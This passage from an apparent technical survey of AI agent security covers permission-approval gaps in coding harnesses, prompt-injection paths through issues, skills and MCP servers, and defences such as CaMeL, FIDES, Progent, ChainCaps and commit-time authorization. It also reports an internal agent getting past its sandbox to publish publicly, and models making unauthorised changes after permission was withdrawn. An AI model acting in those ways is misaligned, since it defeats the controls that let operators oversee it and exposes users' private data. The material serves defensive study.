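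The approval for Vite was incomplete because Eff(τ) was {process, file} and Rep(p) was only {process}. One execution with an omitted effect is enough to show that an approval is incomplete, but even a hundred without one would not prove it complete, because the next could take a different path.

A harness could meet the condition by naming all six effects on every prompt, which would tell the user nothing, so a complete record is useful only if it is also reasonably precise. A complete record can also leave out what the user needs to know because the six kinds of effect are coarse. "File" covers both a temporary cache and a list of passwords, and "network" does not give the destination.

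### Why a stricter rule cannot repair an incomplete record

Suppose two projects use the same installation command, and the harness produces identical records for both. In one project the command only runs the installer, but in the other it also runs a script that an attacker added to change files. A rule based only on the record cannot allow the harmless installation and block the other, because its input is the same in both cases.

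Randomizing the decision does not help, for the same reason as in Dong and colleagues' bound on false progress notes. A rule that approves this record with probability x is right about the harmless installation with probability x and about the harmful one with probability 1 − x, so it cannot always be right about both.

A careful person who decides from the record alone faces the same limit as a program, but can get past it by opening the project's files. Automated reviewers may have the same difficulty. Claude Code's reviewer would normally not see an installation script that came with the project, and Codex's could read the script but rarely runs such checks.

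According to Zhang and colleagues, the harness has four options if it can't get more information. It can name every effect that either execution might have, ask again before the extra effect happens, refuse the command, or run it in a sandbox that prevents the extra effect.

### How many records omitted an effect

Zhang and colleagues compared 111 approval records with evidence of what then ran, such as transcripts and changed files. The cases covered nine ways one command can trigger others, including package scripts, container builds and Git hooks. Of the 111 records, 40 omitted at least one effect that occurred.

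In the study, a harness could have closed 27 of these 40 gaps with information available before the decision. General knowledge of the command, such as the fact that installations usually write files, reduced the number to 17, and reading the project's own scripts and configuration reduced it to 13.

| Where the records came from | Records | Omitted an effect | After adding general knowledge of the command | After adding project metadata |
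|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases built by the researchers | 60 | 30 | 15 | 13 |
| Shared test cases, used to check the recording method | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Public software projects | 11 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 111 | 40 | 17 | 13 |

The overall share of 36% depends on how many cases of each type the researchers included, so it does not estimate how often approvals are incomplete in ordinary work. The figure for public projects, 10 out of 11, is more realistic but still too high for a general estimate, because the researchers chose projects in which they had already found commands that trigger others. The counts also depend on what qualifies as an effect. For example, a program that only read an environment setting did not count as changing it.

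General knowledge closed every gap for several kinds of software build, but it closed none of the six gaps involving MCP servers, because a tool's name does not show what the server behind it does. In two of those six cases, an agent's call to a documentation tool also used the network. A 123-byte configuration file showed beforehand that the server was remote. A harness that reads such files could warn the user, but the files would not show what a remote server does with the request.

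### Predicting effects before the decision

Explaining an omission afterwards is easier than predicting it, so Zhang and colleagues also tested whether they could predict omissions in advance. They wrote a program that reads a project's scripts and configuration and predicts which of the six effects a command will have. They then chose 18 workflows from 18 projects they had not used before. Extra effects were likely in nine, and the other nine were low-risk and served as a comparison. The researchers finalized the program and its predictions before running any of the workflows.

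One workflow failed during setup. In the other 17, predictions from the command alone missed 10 effects, and predictions that also used project files missed 3. About 94% of predicted effects occurred with either method, so the improvement did not come from indiscriminately predicting more effects. The three remaining misses were all file changes, and there are none if we exclude cache files written by Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a harness can predict most effects of this kind without running the command.

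The prediction program is also fast, taking at most about 0.17 seconds, including startup, in nearly all runs. Extra prompts are a bigger drawback than the delay. The researchers tested a cautious policy that requested another approval whenever the project files revealed a triggered script, an added effect or a warning. It did so for 17 of the 18 workflows, including eight of the nine low-risk ones. In nine of the 17 workflows that ran, the only effects were those already predicted from the command alone.

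A policy that requires approval for nearly everything does little to separate risky commands from routine ones, and people stop reading prompts that appear too often. A harness could give users more information without prompting more often, either by adding the predicted effects to prompts it already shows or by interrupting only for effects that the user's rules treat as serious. Zhang and colleagues tested neither policy, and their study had no human participants, so it does not show whether people would make better decisions with the extra information.

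Some effects also can't be reliably predicted before approval, even with faster software. If an installation script downloads and runs another script, the second script's contents may not be on the computer when the user decides whether to approve the installation. The harness can predict network use, but it can't reliably predict what else the second script will do.

### A commit that included too much

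A second preprint from September 2026, *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026), examines a wider set of mismatches between what a user approved and what the harness ran. Its title is almost the same as that of Zhang and colleagues' paper, but it covers cases in which a different agent or a later session uses the approval. It is a working draft about one product, Claude Code, running one model, so its figures are preliminary.

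In one test, the user had approved an exact command that commits code with a fixed message. The project had a hook that added every changed file to each commit, as some real projects do, and the changed files included a page of scratch notes that the user did not mean to commit. The agent's task was harmless, and nothing it read contained an attack.

The commit included the notes in 9 of 20 runs (45%, 95% confidence interval 26% to 66%). In ten other runs, the agent tried to commit only the relevant file, which would have been safer, but the harness denied the command because it did not match the approved wording. In the last run, the agent attempted no commit. Every commit that went through therefore included the notes, and the 45% measures how often the agent used the broader, approved command.

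Calling the extra file "unintended" relies on a policy Wang set in advance, that an approval covers only what its text names or directly produces. A developer who knows about the hook might consider the notes part of the commit. The runs were also not fully independent, because the computer gave each new session a summary of an earlier one.

In another test, the computer ran a different program with the same name as the approved one, and the harness did not detect the substitution in any of 20 runs. In one run, the model wrote that it should not use its read permission to make a change and declined to make one, but the substituted program had already made one. Good behavior by the model cannot prevent changes made by the program that its command actually runs.

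### What a signed approval can check

Wang also built a defence, a signed approval that expires. A program that checks the agent's tool calls holds a secret key. It issues an approval by computing a code from the key and seven details: the person, the agent, the session, the tool, the arguments, the scope and the expiry time. The code should be impossible to forge without the key. Before each tool call, the program recomputes the code from the details of that call and denies the call if no valid approval matches.

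To test this, Wang applied the check to the recorded runs:

| Mismatch with the approval | Without the signed approval | With it |
|---|---|---|
| A helper agent used the main agent's approval | 18 of 19 runs | 0 of 19 |
| A session used an approval marked as belonging to an earlier one | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| An approved test command started a script that read an extra file | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
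| An approved commit included an extra file | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The approval's signature includes the agent and session, so the check blocked reuse by a different agent or session. The session test used an invented identifier for the earlier session, so it did not test a real approval given one day and reused the next. The check also blocked all six live attempts that Wang ran with these two mismatches, and none of those six sessions completed its task. The check has not been tested for whether it can allow a legitimate handover to a helper while blocking an improper one.

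The signature made almost no difference to the other two mismatches. The approved commit has the same person, agent, session, tool and wording whether or not a hook is present, so the code matches, and the hook runs only after the check has finished. The check stopped only one run, in which the agent had added a second, harmless command to the approved one. The impossibility result applies here too, because two commits with identical details can have different effects.

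Checking for changes between the approval and the commit would not have helped either, since the hook was there from the start. The harness would have had to inspect the hook before the user decided. Zhang and colleagues' program reads Git hooks, so it could have warned that one would run. But a commit changes files with or without the hook, so the user would not have learned from the label "file" alone that her notes were about to be added to the commit.

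### Approval checks that never ran

Both studies cover approvals that someone gave, but an approval setting can also fail because the harness never applies it. In *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, a separate group, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), tested malicious skills on 11 open-source agents. With approvals turned off or set to automatic, they verified 104 ways that text in an installed skill could lead to harm, such as disclosing or altering a file.

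The researchers then removed automatic approval from the eight agents with configurable approval settings, which accounted for 89 of the 104 vulnerabilities. The settings clearly blocked 40 of these. Another 18 did not recur, but they found no evidence that the settings were the reason. The remaining 31 (35%) were still exploitable.

In 9 of the 31 cases, the user's settings covered the action, but the harness never checked them. In the other 22, the settings worked as designed but did not cover the operation. Some covered commands but not file access, and others treated reading as harmless. Attacks that disclosed a file survived in 14 of 20 cases. One agent accounted for 22 of the 31 surviving vulnerabilities and three agents had none, so the average is a poor guide to any one product.

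This test involved no people, and it treated every approval request as refused or left it unanswered. That is the most favourable assumption for approval prompts, because real users approve many of the dangerous actions they see. The 31 attacks succeeded without a user mistakenly approving anything.

An operator can test for this kind of failure by having the agent attempt a harmless action that the settings should block. A refusal in the log shows that the permission check ran, at least for that tool and mode. The absence of damage is weaker evidence, since the model may have chosen a different action.

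### What an approval request should show

A useful approval request has to be short, or people will not read it. These studies and the earlier attacks suggest that it should state the target, any data that will leave the system, any lasting changes, and when the approval expires.

The approval prompt should show the actual file, account or repository that the action will affect, and whether it is public. A displayed name does not always identify the real target. In GhostApproval, a Wiz finding cited by Zhang and colleagues, the path shown to the user concealed a different target. The harness should take these details from the pending action rather than from the agent's description of it. Wang found that in 2 of 20 runs, the agent's description did not mention the file its command touched. Wang also describes the Verifiable Action Card, a design for browser agents that builds the prompt from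 the pending action, displays it where the agent cannot alter it, and compares the prompt with the pending action again before the action runs.

When an action would send data out, the user needs to know what the data is and where it will go. The risk can depend on earlier steps. In the triage example, posting a comment is risky because the agent has already opened private code. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a ledger that tracks where data came from and shows what the action awaiting approval would do in combination with earlier steps. When the ledger's monitor was used to block actions, it sharply reduced the number of unsafe effects.

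Lasting changes include deletions, new schedules, altered permission settings and scripts that will run later. Wu and colleagues give their automated approver a report of a command's effects and tell it to look for behaviour that the command sets up for a later installation, build, commit or startup. They also tell it not to treat a lack of observed network use as proof of safety. An approval prompt for a person should likewise distinguish "no network use found" from "this command cannot use the network".

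A user who clicks "allow" should know whether she is approving one action, all similar actions in this session, or all similar actions from now on, and whether helper agents may use the approval too. The saved allow rules that Wang tested in Claude Code do not record the session in which the user created them. A harness could limit each approval to one action by default and require a separate choice for anything longer.

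The choices an approval prompt offers also matter. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed approval prompts in research and in products, and found that some let the user edit an action before approving it. With that option, a developer in the commit test who saw the extra file could remove it without stopping the work.

After the decision, the harness should save what the user saw. *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that a log may keep the outcome of an approval without the evidence the person reviewed. From such a log, an investigator could confirm that the maintainer clicked "allow" but not whether the prompt had warned her.

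For the triage agent's comment, the approval request could show the full text and add: "Post publicly on issue 212. The agent opened three private files during this task. Other people may copy the comment before you can delete it. This approval covers this comment only." The maintainer could read that in a few seconds, and the mention of private files would give her a reason to check the comment for private code.

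## Narrow permissions, isolation and data-flow rules

Even a clear approval request protects the private code only if the maintainer reads it and recognises the danger. A token without access to the private repository protects the code even when an attacker has deceived the maintainer, the agent and the automated reviewer. The operating system can impose similar limits, as can software that tracks where data came from. These controls also restrict legitimate work, so a fair test has to count both the attacks and the legitimate work they prevent.

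### Credentials for one job

The triage agent uses one token to read issues, read private code and post comments. The harness could instead give it a read-only token while it handles the issue, and withhold the posting token until a later step. A hostile issue could still mislead the agent, but the code host would reject any attempt to post with the read-only token.

A token limited to one repository would have stopped Invariant Labs' attack, and some jobs allow even narrower limits. An agent that handles one customer's complaint needs only that customer's record. If the service doesn't offer permissions that narrow, the operator can put a small program between the agent and the service. The program holds the broad token and passes on only requests about that customer.

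A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen token. At Cline, a one-hour token would probably have expired about two weeks before the attacker used it. But a short lifetime does little to prevent the triage leak, because the agent can read the private code and post it within a minute.

An agent's access can also shrink during a run. The agent might start with every tool and lose the comment tool as soon as it opens an issue written by a stranger. Runs that read only trusted text would keep every tool. The rule is crude, though, because one message from a stranger stops the agent from doing some of what its user asked for.

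*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company narrows access for its own staff. Its rules let Codex view code changes and inspect running systems without approval, but this permission does not cover commands that alter those systems. OpenAI also keeps connector credentials in the operating system's protected store instead of ordinary files. This makes the credentials harder to copy, but a deceived agent can still misuse a connector that has them.

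### File and network limits

By default, the sandbox in OpenAI's Codex lets commands write in the project folder, but it keeps everything in the folders that hold Git's data and Codex's settings read-only. This would block the kind of settings change that the GitHub Copilot attack relied on. It also protects Git hooks in their usual folder, though some projects keep theirs elsewhere.

Codex's cloud version separates setup from the agent's work. During setup, the machine can use the network to install packages and can read any secrets the user has configured. Codex removes those secrets before the agent starts, and by default the agent works offline. A hostile file could still mislead the agent, but the agent would have no configured secrets to steal and no network for sending data out. A malicious package is more dangerous because its installation script runs during setup, when the secrets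 and the network are both available.

A sandbox can also reduce interruptions, since commands confined to it have less need for approval. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use of Claude Code. Most actions in OpenAI's sample of internal actions stayed inside the sandbox, which also suggests that sandboxing can reduce prompts. Neither result measures how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

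Isolating an agent protects only what the operator keeps outside the isolated environment. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access in a container, a malicious project can steal anything in that container, including Codex's own credentials.

### Why an allowed destination can still carry data out

An operator who needs some network access can allow only certain sites. Codex's optional network filter permits no outside destination until someone adds one to its list, and block rules override allow rules. OpenAI's own configuration blocks a well-known site for sharing text.

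A list of permitted sites restricts where requests can go, but not whose account receives the data or who can read it there. The Nx malware posted stolen secrets in public repositories on GitHub. Developers who depend on GitHub would have had to permit it, so such a list would not have stopped the theft. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives an example in which a sandbox permits email and a deceived agent puts sensitive data in a plausible message.

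A tighter design would limit the account and the operation too. For example, a program outside the sandbox could hold the GitHub token and accept changes only to one named repository. It would also have to reject any other token in a command, because an attacker could otherwise send the data to their own account.

Even with this program in place, the agent could put private code in a permitted change to a public repository. To prevent that, the software has to track whether text came from a private source.

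### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps hostile text away from the model that decides what to do. A privileged model plans the work, and a quarantined model handles untrusted text. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), CaMeL implements the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023.

Suppose the maintainer asks CaMeL to identify the component that issue 212 concerns, search the company's code for related problems and reply to the reporter.

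1. The privileged model sees her request but not the issue. It writes a short program that reads the issue, extracts the component's name, searches the code and posts a reply.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When a step requires someone to understand the issue, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which must answer in a fixed format.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may have access to it. The component's name came from a stranger, and the search results are private.
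4. Before each tool call, a policy for that tool checks the labels. The comment tool's policy can refuse to put private data on a public issue.

A hostile issue cannot add a step to this plan, because the privileged model finished the plan without reading the issue. The attacker can still influence the values, for example by getting the quarantined model to name the wrong component. The final check would keep private search results out of the comment even with no attacker present, because it depends on the labels.

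Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks, but give no attack success rate or comparison with an unprotected agent. Their citation for the 67% figure leads to an unrelated paper, so it is only a rough guide. They also estimate that using two models doubles the number of model calls, and warn that an organisation with hundreds of tools could have inconsistent policies.

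CaMeL's labels do not cover every way information can leak. If a private number determines how many times a program fetches a web page, the page's owner can learn the number by counting requests. None of the requests contains the number, so checking their contents would not reveal the leak.

### FIDES: hiding only what is untrusted

CaMeL's fixed plan suits tasks whose steps are clear from the request. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets the agent plan as it works. FIDES adds labels to the ordinary loop of model and tool calls.

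Each piece of data has one label for whether FIDES trusts its source and another for who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result keeps only the readers they have in common:

readers(x and y together) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ana, Ben and Carla can read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev can read another, only Ben and Carla can read a summary of both. The summary also counts as untrusted if either document is untrusted. Before each tool call, a policy can require that the agent chose the action based only on trusted text and that every recipient is allowed to read the data.

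Under data-flow rules alone, one email from a stranger would make the whole conversation untrusted and block most later actions. FIDES avoids this by replacing the untrusted parts of a tool result with placeholders. The planning model might receive an email's date but only a placeholder for its body. It can pass the placeholder to another tool without the text entering its context. To extract information from the text, it can query an isolated model, whose answer is also replaced with a placeholder.

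When a task requires the planning model to see the isolated model's answer, FIDES can restrict that answer to "yes" or "no", or to an item from a fixed list. An attacker might still cause a wrong answer, but a single yes or no is too short to contain instructions.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, comparing it with an ordinary agent that tracked the same labels but hid nothing. The table shows the share of user tasks completed when no attack was present and the number of attacks that succeeded in separate runs. The researchers corrected AgentDojo's scoring by hand.

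| Agent | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The policy checks made the ordinary agent as secure as FIDES but cut its average completion rate across the four workplaces from 84% to 42%. FIDES with checks completed 50%. Costa and colleagues emphasise this eight-point gain over the ordinary agent with checks, but for a user who now has no protection, switching to FIDES with checks would lower the completion rate by 34 points.

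Much of that loss came from GPT-4o, which confused placeholders and made unnecessary calls that exposed it to untrusted text. FIDES with checks completed 68% of the travel tasks when it used OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, compared with 41% when it used GPT-4o. Newer models would probably do better still. Other tasks failed by design, such as a banking task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

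The zero in the last column means that no attack broke the policy, though attackers may still have achieved some of what they wanted. AgentDojo counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, but the researchers did not consider them real successes. Across all the designs, the cases they removed included calls that the policy had blocked, changes to text that did not affect the agent's plan, and actions that the policy allowed, such as an attacker's Slack message with no link and no confidential data.

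### Progent: rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a language for rules about tool names and arguments. One rule might let the agent read the latest 20 emails, and another might let it send Slack messages only to Alice. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, but it does not track data.

A model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent reads anything untrusted. It can propose changes as the agent learns more. Let A(P) be the set of calls that the current policy P allows. Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only if

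A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

This means that P′ allows only calls that P already allowed. A solver, a program that settles such logical questions, compares the two policies. If the new policy allows any additional call, Progent requires approval. Hostile text might lead the model to request more access, but it cannot make the solver classify a broader policy as a narrower one.

Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent. On both benchmarks, agents completed about as many of their users' tasks with Progent as without it.

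To represent a careless user, the researchers ran these tests in a mode that approved every expansion of access, so the results provide little evidence about the guarantee. Most of the protection came from the first set of rules, which cut attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5% without any later changes. When a person reviewed the first rules and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few to read.

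*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because people make mistakes when writing policies by hand, and a model that updates the policies can itself be vulnerable. It suggests having a separate, isolated model evaluate the updates. The solver addresses part of the second criticism, but somebody still has to judge each expansion correctly.

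Sharma and colleagues' independent test supports Progent's claim about usefulness, but Progent let through more unneeded calls there than the 1.0% might suggest.

Progent is easier to add than FIDES because it sits between the agent and its tools and needs no labels on the data, but it also misses more attacks. For example, a Progent rule could let the triage agent comment only on issue 212, but the agent could still post private code there if the rule allows any text. FIDES would block that comment because the text came from a private source.

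### ChainCaps: limits that follow the data

A chain of tools can hide where data came from. An agent might read a salary spreadsheet, combine it with public figures, summarise the result and email the summary. Each tool has permission for its own step, but the email contains salary data that should have stayed inside the company. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this permission laundering in *ChainCaps*.

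ChainCaps attaches a budget to each piece of data, which lists what the agent may still do with it. When a tool t turns the inputs x₁ to xₖ into an output y, the output's budget is

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

Pass(t) is the most that tool t may pass on. Suppose a company allows an agent to display salary data but not send it, and to display or send public figures. The agent may then display a summary that draws on both but may not send it, even after rewriting it repeatedly.

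FIDES applies the same principle to readers, but a budget can be more specific, allowing one website or folder and excluding another. ChainCaps also tracks the text in the model's context, and anything the model writes inherits the combined limits of everything it has read. This is cautious because the model may not have used all of that text.

The researchers tested five models on 56 attack tasks and 26 harmless ones, running each task three times. Attacks succeeded in 25.2% to 67.8% of runs without ChainCaps and in 0% to 4.8% with it. The agents still completed 96% to 100% of the harmless tasks. But in a separate set of difficult harmless tasks, ChainCaps wrongly blocked 45%. That fell to 20% when it cleared the accumulated limits between tasks.

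Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved commands whose contents ChainCaps could not inspect. For example, an agent could write private data into a script and run the script later. ChainCaps sits between the agent and its connectors, so controlling what happens inside a running command also requires a sandbox.

The results also depend on who describes the tools. An operator has to list the limits on each data source and the effects of each tool:

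| Who wrote the descriptions | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100% | 100% |
| People following a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| People without such guidance | 27.3% | 50% |

The sample may be small, since the percentages are consistent with as few as 11 attacks. Still, the worst descriptions let most attacks through and blocked half of the legitimate work. The checklist made up most of the difference, which is encouraging for organisations without experts.

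### Permission at the moment of change

An agent can follow every rule about data and still act on permission that is no longer valid. Suppose a release manager approves a deployment, then withdraws the approval while the agent is preparing to deploy. The files have not changed, so a check on the files passes and the agent deploys them.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, found 17 published notices of related vulnerabilities in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all since fixed. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running the approved command in another folder. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after a relevant fact had changed. For example, someone could rewrite a script after the user had approved it.

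One proposal, commit-time authorization, checks permission at the last point where the system can still withhold a change. The service must have one complete, current justification for that exact change, and must check it in the same indivisible step as making the change. If the check came earlier, someone could withdraw the approval between the check and the change.

The same approval must be both live and for the current version. Suppose approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and a manager gives approval 4 for that version but then withdraws it. A check that tests these conditions separately might let the change through because approval 3 is still live and approval 4 names the current version, even though no live approval covers a change to version 8.

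When one service holds the approvals and another makes the change, the approval service can issue a reservation that works once, for one exact change, and soon expires. An unused reservation remains valid until it expires, even if a manager withdraws the original approval. A shorter lifetime leaves less time for a change to go through after its approval is withdrawn, but it also gives a slow task less time to finish.

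Such a check can also compare too many details. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) proposes exact matching for the action, the person and the policy, but not for internal reference numbers that software may regenerate without changing anyone's authority. Requiring those numbers to match could make the service refuse valid work.

Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents would notice changes in permission by themselves. The agents were told to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. In 36 runs per model, the approval or a condition changed during the task. When the models were not notified, GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorised change in 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. When they were notified, the counts fell to 1 and 0. When they were not notified but could check the status themselves, GPT-5.6 Sol made 2 unauthorised changes and Sonnet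 22. The models mostly obeyed the rule when they knew the current status, but could not be relied on to check it.

In a coding test, three models tried to publish software after someone had silently withdrawn permission. A service that checked only the files published it in all 12 runs, while a service with the full check published it in none. The full check did not stop all useful work, because after 11 of the 12 refusals the agents published to a separate test site, which their instructions permitted.

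Santos-Grueiro also used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the design. The proof assumes that every protected change goes through the check, that the services issuing approvals are honest and that the policy names every relevant fact. It does not show that the working software matches the design or recovers correctly from a crash. His two prototypes that span separate services do not meet one of the proof's conditions about how approvals record versions.

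The other designs have similar gaps between proof and practice. FIDES can provably stop private data from flowing directly into a forbidden place, but someone who watches which tools the agent calls may still infer a little about that data. The ChainCaps theorem assumes that the system can detect the data moving, so the attacks that got past ChainCaps do not contradict the theorem. An implementation can also fail to follow its design, as Gemini CLI's did in bypass mode.

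A test checks working software, but only on the cases someone tried. FIDES's test did not include the restricted yes-or-no answers, so its results don't show how well that feature works.

### The triage agent, redesigned

The maintainer can use these ideas without installing any of the research systems. She can split her agent in two and put an ordinary program between the parts.

The reader is a model that sees one public issue. It has no secrets, shell, network access or tool that can change anything. It fills in a form by choosing one of 20 components, one of 4 severity levels, whether the report is a duplicate, and one of 5 standard replies. The program adds the issue number itself and rejects a form with any other content.

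The writer receives the form but never the issue's text. Its token expires after an hour and lets it label issues and post comments in the public repository. The writer can be an ordinary program because it only applies labels and prepares the chosen reply. The maintainer sees the exact reply before it is published, and her approval covers posting that text once, on that issue.

Neither part can open private code. If the maintainer needs to search it, she starts a separate session that has a read-only token and cannot post. She describes the problem to that session in her own words.

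The form has 20 × 4 × 2 × 5 = 800 possible combinations, so it carries at most about 9.6 bits of information (log₂ 800). An attacker can influence which combination the reader chooses, but cannot put a sentence, a web address or an instruction in the form.

| Path in the original agent | After the redesign | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile issue gets private code into a public comment | Gone | The reader and writer have no access to private code |
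| A hostile issue runs commands, as at Cline | Gone | The reader has no shell and shares no cache with other jobs |
| A hostile issue gets the agent to delete code | Gone | The writer's token does not cover code |
| A thief uses the writer's token later | Smaller | The token expires after an hour and covers only labels and comments |
| A hostile issue gets the wrong label or reply | Remains | The reader can still choose the wrong item on the form |
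| An attacker floods the project with issues | Remains | The redesign does not limit how many issues strangers open |
| The maintainer pastes private code into a public reply | Remains | She has access to both |

The maintainer should test her own version of the design, since it may not work as intended. She could use each token to request a private file from the code host and confirm that the request fails. She could also put a distinctive, harmless phrase in a test issue and check that it never reaches the writer, including through error messages.

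She could later reopen a path for leaks by adding a small convenience, such as letting the private session send the writer a yes-or-no answer about whether the code contains a known bug. Each public reply could then reveal up to one bit about the private code. An attacker who could choose the questions would need at least 128 replies to learn a 128-bit key, which is slow but possible if nobody limits the number of replies. A free-text field could reveal the whole key in one reply.

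### Usefulness, effort and permitted harm

The redesigned agent is less helpful than the original. A reporter gets one of five standard replies, and the maintainer has to start any search of private code herself. She could preserve more of the original agent's usefulness by keeping it for reports from colleagues and using the redesign only for strangers, provided that colleagues do not paste strangers' text into their reports.

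How much other users lose by separating planning from reading depends on their work. Costa and colleagues classify 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 44% of its banking tasks as ones where the agent's next step depends on what it reads. The separation therefore suits an assistant that summarises email better than one that makes payments based on the contents of invoices. Paying invoices automatically is also more dangerous, so the tasks most affected may be ones that needed a person's approval anyway.

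The effort of writing policies is a stronger objection for large organisations. The maintainer has only two tokens and one form to manage, but a company with hundreds of tools needs rules for all of them and has to review those rules whenever a connector changes. A model can write a first draft, as in Progent, but someone should check it, given the errors that models made in AuthBench. Rules are probably easier to write for AgentDojo's small set of clearly named tools than for a real computer's files.

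Even a perfect policy allows some harm, because an attacker can misuse an action that the task needs. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attacker from steering an agent towards his own product when the user has asked the agent to choose one. In the redesigned triage agent, an attacker could claim that someone else's report of a serious security flaw duplicates his own, and the reader might accept the claim. The worst result would be that the agent closes the serious report before the maintainer sees it. She could prevent this by keeping duplicates open until she has looked at them.

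## Monitoring action sequences and undoing damage

Someone still has to notice when the redesigned triage agent picks the wrong label, or when an attacker floods the project with issues. Monitoring deals with actions that the other controls have allowed. It can connect steps that looked harmless individually, stop the next steps, and give the maintainer the information she needs to repair the damage.

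Monitoring can't retrieve data that has already left the system. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal agent, instructed to post its results only to Slack, that got past its sandbox and published them in a public pull request on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the request, but several people in a public competition had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

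### What a useful log records

A log that lists only tool calls shows what an agent did but not why. To reconstruct an exploit chain, an investigator needs five facts about each step:

- The agent's own identity. If an agent runs on an employee's credentials, the log can't separate its actions from hers. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from four other countries co-wrote, recommends giving each agent a separate identity with its own keys.
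- The origin of the content it read. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that a monitor may see an action but not the stored material that prompted it. Without the origin, a theft that began with a stranger's email can look like a mistake by the agent.
- The approval or rule that allowed the action, so that the operator knows which one to tighten.
- The tool call with its arguments, because "sent an email" doesn't identify the recipient.
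- The observed effect, because a command can fail or change files that it never mentions.

The agent must not be able to alter this record. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs security patches. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol doesn't require tool calls to be logged. The operator therefore depends on whatever the harness or the outside service records.

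OpenAI keeps such logs of its own staff's use of Codex. Ordinary security software on a laptop records when a program starts, a file changes or something tries to open a network connection. Codex can also export the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool results, use of MCP servers, and the network requests that its filter allowed or blocked. These exports cover most of the list above. The tool results include text that the agent read, though someone may still have to work out who wrote it.

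When the security software reports something unusual, a second AI agent reads the Codex logs and compares the activity with the user's original request. It passes its analysis to OpenAI's security staff, who decide whether the activity was expected, a harmless mistake or something to escalate. The second agent may also read the attacker's text in those logs, so the staff's own review is an important safeguard. OpenAI hasn't published how long this process takes or how many alerts are false.

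### Three ordinary steps in a dangerous order

Suppose the maintainer also sells support contracts, and a separate agent answers her customers' email. Allow rules let it read incoming mail, look up customer records and upload documents to customers' websites. One morning the log for this agent contains three entries:

| Tool call | Origin of the content | Rule that allowed it | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
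| Read a message | Unknown outside sender | Read incoming mail | The message enters the agent's context |
| Open 40 customer records | The company's database | Look up customers | Private data enters the agent's context |
| Upload a file to a new website | The agent, after reading both of the above | Send documents to customers | None, because the monitor stopped the upload |

All three actions are part of the agent's job, and the allow rules permit each one. In each session, the monitor tracks whether the agent has read text from an outsider and whether it has opened private records. Once the agent has done both, the monitor stops any transmission to a destination that isn't on the maintainer's list and prompts her to decide what to do.

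The run is dangerous because the upload comes last. If the agent had uploaded the file first, it would have had no private records to send. If it had read the message last, the sender could not have influenced the upload. Swapping only the first two steps would not make the run safe, because the records would still be in the agent's context when it read the message.

Stopping the upload could be a false alarm, since a genuine customer may want an invoice sent to a new accounting site. The log helps the maintainer decide, because a question about one invoice should not require 40 customer records. The monitor has to act before the upload runs, because if it only reviewed the log afterwards, the maintainer would learn about the theft after the records were gone.

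### Tests of sequence-level detection

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested a similar rule on 2,158 recorded runs from AgentDojo and a benchmark for conversational agents. Once an agent had read any data, their guard required approval for any call that could send something to an unlisted destination. They could identify the harmful action in 29 of the 47 successful attacks, and the guard would have stopped it in all 29. A simpler rule that only separates reading from writing would have stopped it in 18 of those 29.

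The guard caught the 11 additional cases only because it treated web page requests as a possible way to send data out. When the researchers treated these requests as ordinary reading, the guard also caught only 18. The gain came from recognising one overlooked channel, which is useful but doesn't show that tracking the sequence helps with other kinds of attack.

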